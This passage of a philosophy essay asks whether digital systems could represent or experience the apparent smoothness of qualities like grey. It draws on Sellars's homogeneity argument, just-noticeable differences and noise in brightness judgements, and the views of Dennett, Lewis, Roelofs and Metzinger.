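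But even with steps between shades, each of the thousand greys would look uniform throughout, and an artificial subject would have to represent that uniformity. This is easy if a description is enough. A drawing program can store a grey rectangle as the positions of its corners and a single number for its colour. This describes every part of the rectangle as the same grey, however far someone enlarges it, even though the computer stores the description in separate bits.

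Sellars could reply that this file describes a rectangle the way a telegraph message describes a chess game. It explains how a system could think of an area as uniformly grey, but not how it could have a sensation of grey. This reply would be just as strong if there were only ten greys, so discovering that quality comes in steps would not answer it.

### Matching human judgements of brightness

A computer with one value per JND would have about as many greys as a person can tell apart, but it would make different mistakes. On the standard account of noise, people pick the brighter of two patches half a JND apart about 63% of the time. Suppose a computer rounds each patch's brightness to the nearest stored value, picks the patch with the higher value, and guesses if the values are equal. The table shows how it would perform on such pairs, with noise of about one JND in the designs that include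 noise.

| Stored values | Noise | Bits per stored value | Score on pairs half a JND apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per JND | None | 10 | 50% or 100%, depending on the pair |
| Four per JND | None | 12 | 100% |
| One per JND | After rounding | 10 | 50% or 75%, depending on the pair |
| One per JND | Before rounding | 10 | 63% |
| Four per JND | After rounding | 12 | 63% |

Without noise, finer values make the computer better than a person. Adding noise after rounding doesn't solve the problem if there is only one value per JND. The computer's average over many pairs would be about 63%, like a person's, but testing the same pair about 200 times would show whether the computer's true score for that pair was 50% or 75%.

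If noise is added before rounding, 10 bits are enough. A camera could supply some of this noise, since photons reach its sensor at random. If noise is added after rounding, four values per just-noticeable difference (JND) are enough for this test, because patches half a JND apart are always two values apart. A harder test with patches an eighth of a JND apart could still reveal the steps, because the computer would score 50% on some pairs and 57% on others, while a person would score about 53% on all of them.

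Noise also limits how well a person could use infinitely many values. Suppose experienced grey varies continuously, with noise of about one JND, and a person must identify single patches drawn from a set of greys spaced four JNDs apart. About 256 such greys fit into the range of the DICOM standard. Even with a perfect memory for the set, the person would be right only about 94% of the time. A computer can give each of those greys its own value with 8 bits, so human performance gives no reason to require infinitely many values of a machine.

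A machine could match human performance on these tests without experiencing anything. A light meter connected to a random number generator could do so, but few people would conclude that it sees grey. A subject with only sixteen experiences of grey would do badly on the tests but might still see each one as perfectly smooth. The bit counts therefore show what a machine needs to copy human discrimination, but not what it needs to have experience.

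### Grain in space and time

Sellars's argument concerns the parts of a coloured area rather than the number of colours. He says that an ice cube of several colours is ultimately homogeneous in one respect, because every region of it has some colour. His argument would therefore hold even if people could experience only a thousand colours.

Spatial grain would be a more direct challenge. If the visual field consisted of patches that could not be divided further, anyone dividing up a pink area would eventually have to stop, as they would with a group of nerve cells. A computer could then store one value for each patch and leave nothing out. A picture of 7,000 by 7,000 patches, with a million possible colours for each patch, would take 980 million bits, or about 120 megabytes.

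If visual experience were granular, each smallest patch of a pink expanse would still be pink, while a single nerve cell or memory location is not. The principle of reducibility would still require the patch's pinkness to consist in the properties and relations of colourless things. *Sellars without homogeneity* argues that Sellars was right about the limits of current science but that his conclusion does not need the claim about homogeneity. If so, proof that experience has a spatial grain would not refute him.

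Dividing experience into frames in time would not make a colour look less smooth. If a red card looks perfectly even during one 100-millisecond frame, an artificial subject with the same experience has to represent it as even during that frame, whether another frame follows or the experience continues without a break.

Frames would help with a different demand, about the experience of change. If people experienced a violin note growing steadily louder in frames, the fact that a digital processor works in steps timed by a clock would not be a reason to deny that it could experience the note too. The steps would also be far shorter than the frames, since a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in 100 milliseconds.

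Some objections to digital subjects don't depend on smoothness alone. Fekete, who also criticised the two-stage model of discrete percepts, argues that a machine's mental life can't depend on how an outside observer interprets it. In his view, a digital computer that simulates a network of nerve cells matches the real network only partly, and can't have some of the fundamental properties of experience. He concludes that conscious machines, if they are possible, would have to be entirely different from digital computers. If human experience is granular, that might weaken his objection about the properties of experience. It wouldn't answer his objection about interpretation, because a computer could have the right number of values and still need an observer to say what they stand for.

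### Steps that nobody notices

Lloyd (2020), in *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism*, argues that the conscious mind is discrete because people can discern only finitely many positions, moments and levels of a quality such as brightness or sweetness. He would therefore model it as an automaton, a system that moves between separate states. He compares the mind's own resolution to the number of pixels in a digital camera, and the resolution of the senses to that of the lens. A better lens shows finer detail but doesn't add pixels.

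Lloyd's evidence for the mind's resolution comes from introspection, but noise could limit what people discern even if their experience varied continuously. He rules this out by assuming that reality consists only of minds, so nothing concrete can exist unless someone can experience it. Since no one can perceive a continuous range of experience as continuous, he excludes it. Anyone who rejects his assumption can also reject the inference from limited discernment to a discrete mind.

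Even if experience comes in steps, we still need to explain why it seems not to. In *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?*, Dennett offers a partial explanation. He thinks that the smell of violets and a shade of blue seem simple because people can discern only so much detail. If vision were as coarse as smell, a bird flying past would make the whole sky go "all birdish", and people couldn't analyse this quality. People can learn to discern more with practice, as when wine enthusiasts learn to pick out elements of a taste that once seemed simple.

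A computer could have a similar limit. It might store a shade of grey as 10 bits but let the rest of the system use only the complete number. The system could then report that the grey was lighter or darker than another, but it could not report any parts within it. This would explain why the system judged the grey to be simple.

The same explanation may not work as well for the look of an even surface. With practice, a drinker can discover many ingredients in a wine, but practice does not seem to reveal any parts in a uniform patch of pink. Dennett can reply that the relevant parts are in the brain's processing, where practice would not reach them. Sellars would still ask why the result is a smooth pink and not merely a belief that the pink is smooth.

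### Seeming smooth and being smooth

A defender of the possibility of digital subjects can argue that the demand for smoothness concerns how a quality appears, not how many values lie behind it. This removes the third step of the argument without assuming anything about the grain of human experience. Qualities must still appear smooth to the system, and whether a finite system can meet that demand depends on whether an experience can appear smooth without being smooth.

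The critics of panpsychism whom Roelofs discusses argue that human consciousness can't consist of countless tiny experiences, because it would then be "particulate". They say that human consciousness often appears smooth, that it can't appear to be something it isn't, and that it can't be both smooth and particulate. The same reasoning would rule out granular experience in general, so anyone who accepts it can't use the grain of human experience to defend digital subjects.

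As Roelofs points out, the argument depends on what "smooth" and "particulate" mean. If "smooth" means that the person notices no parts in the experience, a smooth experience could still have many parts. If it means that the experience has no parts, people may be wrong to think that introspection shows their experience to be smooth.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a stronger claim, that people know exactly what the qualities of their experiences are. If they did, a quality that seemed simple could have no hidden grain. Lewis took this as a reason to reject the claim. On his view, colours would have to seem smooth to an artificial subject, as they do to people, but the states responsible for its colour experiences could have any number of parts.

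If qualities seem smooth only because people do not represent the grain of their own experience, a digital system could meet the demand for smoothness by also not representing its own grain. That would still leave the question of whether it had any experience at all.

### Subjects unlike people

The demand might also apply only to subjects whose experience resembles ours. Metzinger's 2004 list of features is explicitly about healthy, waking humans. In the same paper, he says that researchers could first choose another class of system, such as monkeys or certain artificial systems, and then look for the physical basis of its experience. A feature of every waking person's experience need not be a requirement for every such system.

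In his summary of *Being No One*, Metzinger describes a minimal form of consciousness that needs only three features. The system must have a single coherent model of the world, the model must present that world as existing now, and the system must be unable to recognise it as a model, which he calls transparency. Smoothness is not one of these features. The blog post *The Ego Tunnel pt 1* (Conscious Entities, 2009) notes that an earlier summary covered only the first six of his conditions, and suggests that the other four, which include the homogeneity of simple qualities, may be at least partly dispensable.

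But transparency may require smoothness. *Reading Thomas Metzinger* (Stafiniak, 2012) reports his view that if simple qualities were not homogeneous, people could introspect the processing behind them, and the world would seem to them like a simulation their own minds were continually generating. If that is right, a subject whose colours visibly broke up into processing steps would recognise, at least in part, that its model of the world is a model. It would therefore lack transparency, one of the three minimal features.

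This would still not require the subject to have endlessly many shades, or even to see colours. It might experience only a few levels of warmth, each with no parts it could detect. An artificial subject would need finely graded colours only if its experience had to be like a human's, and how fine the grades had to be would depend on whether human colours come in steps.
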